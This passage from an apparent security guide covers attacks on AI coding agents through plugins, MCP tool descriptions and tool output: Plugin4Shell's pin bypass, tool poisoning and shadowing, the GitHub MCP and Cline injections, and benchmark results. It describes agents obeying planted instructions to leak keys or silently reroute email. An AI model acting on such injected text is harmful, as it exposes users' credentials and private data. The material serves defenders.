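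The outside source can also be a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory. Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for investigating security flaws, built a repository with ordinary setup instructions and a Python package designed to fail on first use. The error message recommended a command that fetched the attacker's code from a DNS record and ran it. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) notes that neither code reviewers nor the agent could see this code in the repository. Reviewers should therefore look for anything that a script downloads and runs, whatever method it uses. 0DIN wants agents to show users what a command will execute, which would help only if the agent ran the same content it had shown.

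### Repositories that change hands

A repository can get a new owner while its address stays the same. If a developer abandons or renames an account, someone else may be able to register the old name and publish at an address that catalogues still list. An attacker can also steal the maintainer's password.

AIR calls the takeover of a skill's repository SkillJacking. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) cites AIR's finding that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked, reaching 134,000 agents. That averages about 145 agents per skill, so most of these skills were probably not widely used. Both figures come from AIR, which sells a marketplace and a filter for add-ons. The summaries also don't make clear whether criminals took over all these repositories or AIR took over some as a demonstration, which matters for estimating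 how common such attacks are.

When a team approves a skill, it should record which account owns the repository and treat any later owner as an unknown publisher. This check will not detect an attacker using the original owner's account, so the team also needs to control which version it installs.

### Clones that turn malicious later

Attackers can also publish a harmless skill and make it malicious later. In August 2026 the security vendor Zenity described such a campaign on skills.sh, a registry owned by the web company Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and added malicious instructions only after the copies had gathered many installs. The new instructions told agents to collect SSH keys, cloud and database credentials and other secrets and send them to the attackers, according to TechRadar. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had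 reserved, apparently for later attacks.

The skills in one family have 1.7 million installs in total. This is not the number of victims, because a person who installed three of the skills is counted three times. Build pipelines can inflate the total further, as they do with package downloads.

The total also includes installs from before the skills turned malicious. People who installed a clean copy and never updated it did not receive the harmful instructions, and some who installed the malicious version may never have used it. Zenity could not determine the number of victims. It warned that Vercel and Microsoft's removal of the skills does not protect people who already have them, who must delete their copies themselves.

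### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

An attacker can leave a plugin unchanged and alter the setting that starts it. Cursor asked users to approve an MCP server when it first appeared in a project's configuration. Up to version 1.2.4, it did not ask again if someone later changed the command under that server's name. Check Point reported this flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in 2025.

An attacker with write access to a shared repository could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's machine without a warning. Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again when the configuration changes.

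Vendors still disagree about how much protection such settings need. Kwon's *It's not a bug, it's spec* describes a prompt injection that rewrites an editor's MCP configuration when a user opens a project. Kwon says Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to assign vulnerability numbers to this problem in their own tools because changing the file requires the user's explicit permission. He objects that users often gave that permission by installing the editor. This is one developer's account, but any team can test its own editor by changing an approved entry and checking whether it prompts for approval again.

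### How often add-ons turn malicious later

OX Security found that 82 per cent of the MCP servers it flagged were malicious from the first version it observed. This suggests that most attackers do not use a rug pull, in which a server looks clean at first and becomes malicious in a later version.

But the first version OX observed was not necessarily the first published. A researcher who began watching `postmark-mcp` at version 1.0.16 would have recorded it as malicious from the start. OX observed the servers for only a few months, so it may have missed earlier clean versions of other servers. It also could not flag a server whose publisher was still waiting to attack.

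The percentage counts servers, not users. A server that works well for months has time to gain users, while an openly malicious one may disappear within days. If the servers that turned malicious later had on average more than 4.6 times as many users as the other malicious servers, they would account for most of the people exposed. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this. The initial review should still come first because it can stop the larger group of servers. But a team that reviews add-ons and then lets them update freely remains open to attacks on the ones it approved.

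### Commit pinning

Coding agents usually download plugins from Git repositories, and a marketplace is a catalogue of where to find each plugin. Git saves a project's history as a series of commits, each a snapshot of all the files. It identifies each commit by a 40-character hash computed from the files and the earlier history. A branch is a name that points to a commit, and the repository's owner can point it to a different commit at any time.

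A catalogue can pin a plugin by listing the hash of the reviewed commit. The agent should then install exactly that commit, whatever the owner publishes later. Pinning is optional, though. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that anyone who reinstalled a Claude Code plugin received whatever was on the default branch at that moment, with no check of version or content. An attacker who controls the repository of an unpinned plugin can therefore get malicious code installed just by publishing it there.

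### How Plugin4Shell bypassed the pin

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit from Git but did not check that they had received it. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

In three of the agents, the problem came from how Git resolves names. A branch can have the same name as a commit's hash, and when a name matches both, Git uses the branch. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could name a branch after the pinned hash, put different code on it and make it the default branch. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the pinned commit.

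Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit and then passed Git the label `FETCH_HEAD`, which normally refers to whatever Git has just fetched. If the repository's default branch was also named `FETCH_HEAD`, Git used the branch instead. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) says one line of code can fix the flaw by having the agent look up which commit is on the disk and stop if it does not match the pin. A checkout script on GitHub for build pipelines already verified the commit it had received.

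AIR describes the attack as zero-click because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, using the same faulty step. According to Help Net Security, an installed plugin changes only when the marketplace lists a new pinned hash. The attacker therefore needs the marketplace to accept an update, but that update can be harmless. Once the marketplace lists the new hash, the attacker can create a branch with that hash as its name.

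The branch trick also depends on where the plugin's repository is hosted. GitHub rejects branch names that look like full commit hashes, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a marketplace could block this version of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would not protect Gemini CLI.

AIR had working demonstrations against all four agents. Its three projects prove the steps of the attack separately, from getting control of a plugin to defeating the pin, though AIR claims that together they prove the whole chain. The copy of the fake skill that Hoppe examined was on GitHub, where the branch trick would have failed.

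### What the vendors fixed

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Response | What the vendor's own pages show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 | The release notes of 16 June do not mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a change that verifies plugin commits |
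| GitHub Copilot | AIR reported no fix | The changelog has no entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR it would not fix it | Google moved consumer users to its newer Antigravity CLI in June |

The version number for Claude Code comes from AIR, which says Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June. None of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number. A vulnerability scanner that relies on CVE numbers would therefore not have warned a team running an old version. Teams need to check each agent's installed version against the table themselves.

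GitHub responded that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. GitHub's block therefore protects a team from the branch trick only if all its Copilot plugins come from GitHub. Teams that use Bitbucket or their own Git server need a fix in Copilot. GitHub's documentation describes pinned plugins as immune to later branch changes, without mentioning this exception.

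Google advises users to move to Antigravity, which Help Net Security reports does not have the pinning system that Plugin4Shell bypasses. Users who switch are safe from this flaw, but they need another way to keep a plugin at its reviewed version.

### Whether Plugin4Shell was the first of its kind

AIR calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". It argues that earlier research attacked the model or the agent, while Plugin4Shell attacks the marketplaces and repositories that distribute add-ons.

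AIR's earlier work contradicts this. The fake skill exploited a marketplace that did not check linked pages, and SkillJacking exploited catalogues that kept pointing to repositories with new owners. CVE-2025-54136, a Cursor vulnerability from the previous year, also let an attacker replace an approved component through a shared repository. OWASP had listed supply-chain vulnerabilities as a risk category for agents nine months before AIR's announcement.

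Limiting the claim to software flaws in the distribution system itself would exclude deception, takeovers and flaws in an editor's approval dialog, but it would seem to exclude Plugin4Shell too. The faulty check in Plugin4Shell is inside the agent, and AIR stresses that only a change to the agent can fully repair it. It is more plausible that Plugin4Shell was the first published way to bypass plugin pinning in several major coding agents at once. Defenders have to install the fixes whether or not it was the first.

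### Keeping a reviewed add-on unchanged

The most dependable measure is to copy the reviewed plugin into a repository that the team controls and have every agent install it from there. An outside owner then cannot change what the agents receive, even if an agent fails to check its pins. The drawback, as with an internal package mirror, is that the team has to review updates.

A team that keeps using outside repositories should pin each plugin to a commit and check what arrived. If the plugin folder still contains its Git data, `git rev-parse HEAD` prints the hash of the checked-out commit. The team should compare that hash with the one in the catalogue and check that no files differ from the commit. If the folder has no Git data, the team can compare file hashes with those of the reviewed copy, as an installer does with a lock file.

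| What can change | Would an exact version, checked on arrival, stop it? | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases a malicious update | Yes, until someone approves the new version | A review of every update |
| A linked page gets new content | No, because the page is not part of the add-on | A local copy of the instructions |
| The repository gets a new owner | Yes, for the version already approved | A fresh check of the publisher before updating |
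| A harmless clone turns malicious | Yes, for people who installed it earlier | A check of the publisher before the first installation |
| Someone edits an approved configuration | No, if the editor starts whatever the new entry names | An approval that expires when the entry changes |

A saved copy of the remote instructions would have stopped AIR's fake skill only if the reviewer had made the copy while the page was harmless and changed the skill to use it. For a real product, the reviewer should copy the documentation from the vendor's website. The copy will become outdated, especially for new software, so the team has to update it periodically and read the changes.

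An approval should cover one command, one package version and one set of files, and should expire as soon as any of them changes. If it covers only a name, such as "the email server", it may still appear valid after someone has changed the program behind that name. The person who approves an update should see a comparison with the previous version, since a single added line compromised `postmark-mcp` and would be easy to miss in a full rereading.

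*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends turning off automatic updates where an agent does not fully verify plugins. This should apply only to plugin updates, because the fixes for Plugin4Shell arrived as updates to the agents.

Companies also need to limit how add-ons can enter. In November 2026, GitHub gave administrators a setting that forces Copilot's skills, hooks, MCP servers and other extensions to come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. This leaves fewer places to check, but it does not make the plugins safe, so a team using the setting should still restrict which repositories plugins come from.

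### Remote servers that nobody outside can inspect

Most of these measures fail for a remote MCP server because its program never reaches the user's machine. The user has no files to hash and no commit to pin, and the operator can change the program as freely as the tool descriptions.

The host can save the list of tools and their descriptions and require approval if either changes. This detects an operator who rewrites a description, but not one who leaves them unchanged and starts copying the data that agents send. In the sample agent, the company behind the issue tracker could copy this data without visibly changing the tools or their results. Even if the operator publishes its source code, the user cannot confirm that the operator runs that code.

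A malicious remote server may also gain access to more than the data it receives. In October 2026 Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that let a remote MCP server run code on a developer's Windows machine while the developer was logging in to the server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026), Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, told Pillar that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to defend against. Anomaly had nevertheless fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, without publishing an advisory.

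If the operator publishes the server's code, a team can run a reviewed copy on its own machines, where it can again pin the version. Otherwise the team has to judge the operator as it would any company that handles its data, and give the server only data and account access whose misuse the team could tolerate.

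## Connecting tool servers and reading their descriptions

A remote MCP server has to send the agent a list of its tools and their descriptions, even when outsiders can't inspect the server's code. A team can request that list and read it before connecting anything of value. This is worth doing because the model reads the list too, and a description can change what the agent does before anyone has used the tool.

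### From start-up to the first call

When a developer starts the sample coding agent, its host connects to the local file server and the remote issue tracker and requests a tool list from each. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, the July 2026 version of MCP drops the opening handshake between client and server that earlier versions used. Each list contains the tools' names, descriptions and input formats. The input formats can hold more free text, such as a sentence explaining each argument.

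When the developer asks the agent to fix a bug, the model reads the request together with the tool descriptions from both servers, including those for tools unrelated to the bug, before it proposes the first call.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of eleven frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI. None of them checked tool descriptions for suspicious instructions before passing them to the model. Descriptions also don't restrict what a tool can do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that MCP servers declare the format of their inputs and outputs but not what they need to access. A server that claims to search files may therefore also run shell commands.

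### Tool poisoning

The first demonstration of tool poisoning, in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), used a tool that added two numbers and had a third argument, a text field for a side note. Cursor's agent followed instructions in the tool's description to read the user's SSH key and Cursor's MCP settings file, put both in the side note, and hide this behind an explanation of the arithmetic.

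Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed only a simplified summary. Even the expanded view hid the key, so a careful user could have approved the theft. Invariant Labs, which sold protection for agents and now belongs to Snyk, showed that the attack was possible but did not show how often it would work.

In the sample agent, the operator of the issue tracker could add a "context" field to its search tool and claim in the description that searches fail unless the field contains the developer's cloud settings. When the developer asks for earlier reports of a bug, the agent opens the key file with its shell tool and sends the key along with the search. The operator receives the key as an argument in a correctly formatted call to an approved tool.

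### How one server can change the use of another

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server that offered another tool for adding numbers. The tool's description included a claim that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address and did not mention the change. This attack, which researchers call tool shadowing, works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool.

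Suppose the sample team connects a third server, which converts time zones. Its description includes an instruction to put the project's settings file in every issue comment, supposedly to help with debugging. The next time the developer asks the agent to comment on an issue, the agent reads the file through the file server and posts its contents through the tracker server. If the tracker is public, the attacker can read them in the comment. Neither the file server nor the tracker server is malicious, and the log contains only calls to trusted tools. Refusing the time-zone server a token or confining its process would not have prevented the leak.

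The NSA describes a similar demonstration with WhatsApp, where a malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose messages from the trusted WhatsApp server. Attackers can also split an instruction across several descriptions, as in the ShareLock attack mentioned in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026). A reviewer should therefore read the tool lists of all connected servers together, because the model receives them together.

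### Tools with the same or similar names

The sample agent's file server offers a tool called `read_file`. If a newly connected server offers another `read_file`, some hosts may refuse to start, while others may keep both tools or let one replace the other. If the call goes to the wrong tool, that tool's operator learns which file the developer wanted and can return false contents. If two servers both offer `create_issue`, a confidential bug report could go to the wrong company.

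The NSA warns that MCP clients often cannot specify a unique identifier for each tool. Hosts can avoid identical names by adding the server's name to each tool's name or by rejecting duplicates. Neither measure stops a server from offering `read_file_safe`, which the model may choose because the name sounds better. *MCP-DPT* (2026) classifies deceptively similar names as a form of squatting. It also describes a related attack in which a tool's description promotes the tool as the most accurate or as recommended for all tasks. A team should remove tools it does not need, so the model has fewer lookalikes to choose from.

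### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of tool poisoning, built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each of its 1,348 cases adds a poisoned tool to a server's real ones and gives the model a harmless request. The paper tests 16 models in 20 settings, running four of the models both with and without reasoning.

An attack counted as a success if the model proposed calling one of the real tools in a way that would carry out the hidden instruction. The test did not measure whether the call would cause harm when executed. Attacks succeeded in 36.5 per cent of cases on average and in 72.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Changing an argument, such as an email's recipient, worked more often than making the model call an unrelated tool. No model refused in more than 3 per cent of cases. When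 attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the poisoned text.

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results on reasoning support this, since it raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four Qwen3 models. The evidence on model size is mixed. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and attacks on Microsoft's small Phi-4 succeeded twice as often as those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

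Those models are now old. Shaikh and Montaruli, who work for the software-monitoring vendor Dynatrace, tested 18 models in July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They tested each model against 45 attacks in 12 setups (the eleven frameworks, plus OpenAI's interface without a framework). The agents' tools actually ran, and the researchers' server recorded any data it received.

Attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the valid tests. In about two-thirds of these successes, the only evidence was a tool call, such as one that read a planted file or contained the attacker's address. The planted secret reached the researchers' server in 255 valid tests (2.8 per cent). This figure probably understates the danger, because many calls went to dummy tools that could not send anything.

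| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% | Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6% | Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |

Attack success therefore did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. It ranged from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon's Nova Pro. Shaikh and Montaruli consider the developers' safety training the most likely explanation. This is plausible, but they based their attacks on published techniques, which newer models may have seen in training. A low rate is therefore good evidence of resistance to known attacks but weaker evidence of resistance to new ones. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model's response identified the prompt injection, but the model then made the harmful call anyway.

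The two studies' attack success rates are not comparable. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 70.9 per cent of cases in MCPTox and 3.6 per cent in the newer study by Shaikh and Montaruli, who did not test whether the models could complete the same tasks without an attack. A model that rarely completes a tool call would therefore look resistant in their results.

### Why the choice of framework mattered less

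Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. The rate was 34.4 per cent for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, and 4.6 per cent for AG2. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as hardened, because its software failed to complete most of the outgoing calls.

Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6 per cent because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks. Excluding those 14 tests, the rate would be 25 per cent, close to that of most other frameworks. Rejecting duplicate names is useful, but it does not check the text of tool descriptions.

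The researchers reported their findings to four organisations, and all four declined to treat them as flaws in their own software. LangChain replied that its library should pass on MCP information unchanged. Microsoft said its AutoGen framework documents MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's development kit pointed to the host's review of tool calls. As in the dispute over STDIO, each position makes sense for a single component, but together they leave the checking to the team that assembles the agent.

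### Reading a tool list

A reviewer needs the server's full response to `tools/list` because an editor's summary may omit the dangerous part. The safest way to get it is to use a simple test client with no model and no access to real credentials. A local server should run in a disposable container during this check.

The reviewer should read every name, description, argument explanation and annotation. Wang and colleagues found that an effective poisoned description combines a condition for acting, a harmful action and a plausible reason for it. For example, a description might require the agent to read a key before any file operation, as a security check. Prompt injections written for tool outputs usually lack the condition and the reason. When the researchers moved such injections into descriptions, almost none worked.

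A reviewer should question any description that sets rules for other tools, names a file or address unrelated to the tool's purpose, or asks the model to keep something from the user. The reviewer should also ask why a tool takes an argument its task does not need, such as a side note on a tool that adds numbers. Reviewers should have any text in other languages translated before approving it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, instructions written in Chinese or German and presented as compliance rules succeeded 66 per cent of the time.

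Scanners can do only part of this work. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that looked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Some of the attacks it missed were in tool outputs, while others used policy language, foreign languages or invisible characters. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that recommended another tool, which is often sensible within one server, though a rule about another company's server is much harder to justify.

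### Lookalike servers and the official registry

A server with harmless descriptions may still belong to an impostor, as `postmark-mcp` did. *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes*, an April 2026 entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes attackers who used lookalike MCP servers and malicious forks (altered copies of real projects) to steal credentials. The entry is weak evidence. Its AI-generated summary names no server and says researchers observed the attack over four months, but another AI-generated passage on the page says no harm has occurred.

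The official MCP registry can help somewhat with identity. Its entries point to packages on registries such as npm, or to remote server addresses. According to Model Context Protocol, publishers must prove that they control a GitHub account or a web domain, which determines the start of the server's name. For example, only the owner of the GitHub account `alice` can publish under `io.github.alice/`. For container images, Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* describes a further check that a label in the image matches the server's name.

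These checks prove who controls the name, but not that the owner is the company a user has in mind. Anyone can open a GitHub account with a name that resembles a well-known product. Singh says in *The State of MCP Registries*, written for the security vendor SafeDep, that such lookalike names remain a problem. For its issue tracker, the sample team is still safer using a link on the tracker company's own website.

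The registry leaves security scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* says the maintainers remove malware and spam, but not servers with security vulnerabilities or servers that do the same thing as others. A listing therefore doesn't mean that a server has passed a security review, and it doesn't cover the tool descriptions, which the server supplies when a client connects.

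### What authorisation proves

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines how a client gets permission to use a remote server. The client's first request has no token, so the server rejects it and returns information about its authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The developer logs in there through a browser and approves access. The client then receives a token, which it includes in every later request.

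Each token is for one MCP server, and other servers must reject it, which should stop the operator of the sample team's issue tracker from using the team's token on another MCP server. The client must also compare the issuer named in the login response with the one it expected, so that an attacker cannot trick it into sending a login code to the wrong service. This protection is incomplete because authorisation servers are only advised to name themselves, and the client may continue without a name if the server has not announced that it supports this check.

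A valid token shows the tracker that its authorisation server approved the client and what access it granted, but it shows the developer much less about the tracker. The MCP server specifies which authorisation server the client uses, so a criminal can run both and pass every check. The token does not cover the tool descriptions, and even a correctly issued one may grant far more access than the task requires.

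Authorisation is also optional, and local servers that use STDIO are supposed to take their credentials from the environment instead. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which about 41 per cent had no authentication.

### A connection checklist based on the NSA's guidance

None of the nine recommendations in the NSA's May 2026 guidance explicitly calls for teams to read tool descriptions, even though the WhatsApp demonstration in the same document depended on them. The table restates each recommendation as a check and shows how that check affects a malicious description.

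| NSA recommendation | What to check | Effect on a malicious description |
|---|---|---|
| Choose supported projects | The project is still maintained, and someone has audited its code. Run the server locally if possible | Finds it only if the audit includes the descriptions |
| Design for boundaries | Tools for private data are separate from public ones, and outgoing traffic can reach only listed addresses | Limits what it can reach and where data can go |
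| Validate parameters | Each argument fits the expected format, range and context | May stop an altered recipient or an unexpected key |
| Constrain and sandbox tools | Each tool and server has only the access it needs | Limits the damage |
| Sign and verify messages | Messages carry a signature and an expiry time | None if the server's owner wrote it, because this checks only origin and integrity |
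| Filter and monitor outputs | Software inspects each tool's output before the next step | Little, unless the filter also reads tool lists |
| Log tool use | Logs record each call, its exact arguments and the identity behind it | Helps to find the harm afterwards |
| Track and patch vulnerabilities | An inventory lists every server and its version | None, because the description is not a software bug |
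| Scan the network | No unapproved server is running, and none lacks authentication | None, unless the scan finds the malicious server itself |

Signing the issue tracker's tool list would stop someone from altering it on its way to the agent. It would not protect against a malicious description written by the operator, because the signature would still be valid.

A team should add three checks to the NSA's list, besides requiring fresh approval when a tool list changes. Someone should read the complete tool list before the first connection. The host should keep tool names unique across servers and show the full arguments whenever it asks a person to approve a call.

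Keeping servers in separate sessions is the best protection against shadowing, because a description cannot redirect a tool that is absent from the session. Many small servers are not worth connecting at all. The sample agent can already convert time zones with its shell tool, so the team has no reason to connect a time zone server and let another company's text into every session.

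## Handling tool output that may carry instructions

Even if a team removes every unnecessary server and reads every tool description, its agent will still read text from strangers, because legitimate tools return it. An issue tracker, for example, returns whatever people have written in the issues. If an issue contains an instruction and the agent follows it, the agent may cause harm through a second tool, such as a shell or an email client, even though both tools are working correctly. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it instead of talking to the agent directly.

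Suppose a stranger reports a crash in the sample team's software and adds that whoever investigates should post the machine's cloud settings for comparison. A developer asks the agent to look into new reports. The tracker's tool returns the issue exactly as the stranger wrote it, and the agent opens the key file with its shell tool and posts the key in a public comment. The stranger only needed permission to report a bug, whereas tool poisoning would have required control of a connected server.

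Many business systems accept text from outsiders. In September 2025 the security vendor Noma demonstrated ForcedLeak, an attack through a public sales-enquiry form. Instructions typed into the form made Salesforce's Agentforce agent send customer data to an outside address when an employee asked it about the enquiry. In February 2026 Noma demonstrated DockerDash, in which Docker's assistant, Ask Gordon, read instructions in a container image's descriptive labels and passed them to tools that carried them out.

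### The GitHub MCP case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. The server works through the user's own account, which covers public and private repositories. In the demonstration, the user managed one public and one private repository through Anthropic's Claude Desktop.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes how researchers played the attacker by filing an issue in a public repository. In the issue, they praised the project and complained that its author was not widely recognised. They proposed to fix this by reading the README files of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author. The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent used the same server to fetch the issue and read a private repository, then put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change)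 on the public one, where anyone could read it.

Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Agents often get these from several tools, but GitHub's server supplied all three by itself.

The attack through GitHub's MCP server used no bug in the server, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, so GitHub could not fix the problem by correcting faulty code. Invariant's researchers called the problem architectural. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, they thought developers could avoid it by checking each action before approving it, but suspected that many choose "always allow" instead.

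The user's request also made the attack hard for the model to recognise. The user had asked the agent to deal with issues, and a README addition is an ordinary request in an issue. An agent that refused every instruction in an issue could not have done its job. The suspicious step was reading repositories unrelated to the project. The user's token allowed this, so the model had to notice the problem by itself.

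The researchers staged both sides of this attack, so their demonstration shows that the route worked against a widely used agent, but not that criminals have used it.

### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, based on Claude, to sort issues opened on Cline's GitHub page. *Clinejection*, Khan's account of the flaw he discovered there, reports that this agent ran with broad privileges in GitHub Actions, the service that also built Cline's releases.

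Anyone with a GitHub account could start the triage agent by opening an issue. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the agent could run shell commands and edit files. It read the issue's title as part of its prompt, so an attacker could write a title that led it to install an npm package from a copy of the repository that the attacker controlled. The package's installation script could then run any code the attacker wanted on the build machine.

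That machine held no credentials for publishing Cline, but Willison (2026) explains how an attacker could still get them. GitHub Actions can cache downloaded packages so that later runs do not have to fetch them again. Cline's triage workflow and its nightly release workflow used the same name for this cache. The attacker's code could fill the cache beyond GitHub's size limit, causing GitHub to discard the existing files, and then put altered files in their place. The next nightly release would load and run the altered files with access to the release credentials.

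Khan found that these credentials covered npm and two editor extension marketplaces, and that an attacker could have used them to publish production releases of Cline to millions of developers. He made the flaw public on 9 February 2026. According to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, an article by the security vendor grith, his earlier reports had received no response. Cline removed the triage workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials the next day, but deleted the wrong token and noticed the mistake only on 11 February.

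At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used an npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was an installation script that also installed the personal agent OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later, about eight hours after its release, according to a copy of the advisory at Miggo, a security vendor.

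| Stage | What Khan showed to be possible | What the evidence establishes about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Text in an issue title makes the triage agent run outside code | Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got in |
| Credentials | The shared cache exposes three release credentials | The attacker had a working npm token |
| Release | Malicious versions on npm and two extension marketplaces | One unauthorised version on npm |
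| Effect on users | Any code the attacker chooses | An unrequested installation of OpenClaw |

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats the attack as an exploit of the flaw Khan disclosed, and grith adds that the attacker, who was not Khan, found a working example in Khan's test repository. SafeDep, however, notes that no one has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also uses the word "reportedly". The attack probably started with a malicious issue, since it came eight days after the disclosure and used one of the credentials that the flaw exposed.

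Observers also disagree about how much harm the release did. skybrian (2026), in *Postmortem*, quotes Cline's statement that the release contained no malicious code, and objects that installing OpenClaw "doesn't seem benign". Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The title of grith's article describes these as 4,000 compromised machines, although the number of machines may differ from the number of downloads. Cline's users were lucky, because the same line could have installed a credential stealer.

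The attack probably began as text in an issue, then became code on a build machine, and then a package on other people's computers. The usual package defences work at the last stage. Either a one-day waiting period or turning off npm's installation scripts would have kept version 2.3.0 out. After the attack, Cline moved to short-lived credentials for its npm releases.

### How developers try to make models resist

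Most published defences are meant to keep the model from being misled, by marking untrusted text, training the model or adding a detector. The next section covers reducing an agent's access so that a misled model does less damage.

In spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking untrusted text, the framework changes a tool's output before the model reads it, for example by putting a special character between words or encoding the whole passage. The model's standing instructions are to read text in this form as data and never obey it. Simple start and end markers are weaker, because an attacker who knows them can write a false end marker and continue with text that seems to come from the user. Choosing a random marker for each request prevents this attack. All of these methods still rely only on the model's learned tendency not to obey marked text.

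Developers try to strengthen that habit through training. They rank the sources of instructions, usually with their own rules first, the user's request second and tool output last. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. During training, the model sees conflicts between these levels and gets a reward for obeying the higher one. OpenAI now produces many of these conflicts with GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing against each other.

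A ranking does not determine how much authority a user has delegated. When a user asks an agent to follow a project's setup guide, that request gives the guide's instructions authority. The model still has to judge whether each step belongs to the task, and reasonable people could disagree about some steps. The GitHub case had the same difficulty.

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller model, that looks for attacks. Some detectors check tool output before the agent reads it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft's Prompt Shields does this. These detectors have to tell injected instructions from the many legitimate ones in bug reports and manuals, and attackers can get past them by rewording the injection, as they can with skill scanners. Other detectors check the action that the agent proposes. Rewording helps the attacker less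 here, because sending a private file to a public page looks the same whatever text caused it. However, the detector has to know what the user wanted, since the user may have meant to publish the file.

These measures can also make an agent less useful. A detector that blocks too much will stop an agent from reading a security report that quotes an attack, and a model trained to distrust tool output may ignore a legitimate warning. Tests therefore need to measure how much useful work the agent still does as well as how often attacks succeed.

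### AgentDojo and the standard test

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures both and became the model for later tests. It simulates four settings, including a bank account and an office email system, with working tools and invented data. The first version had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case combines a task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a different account.

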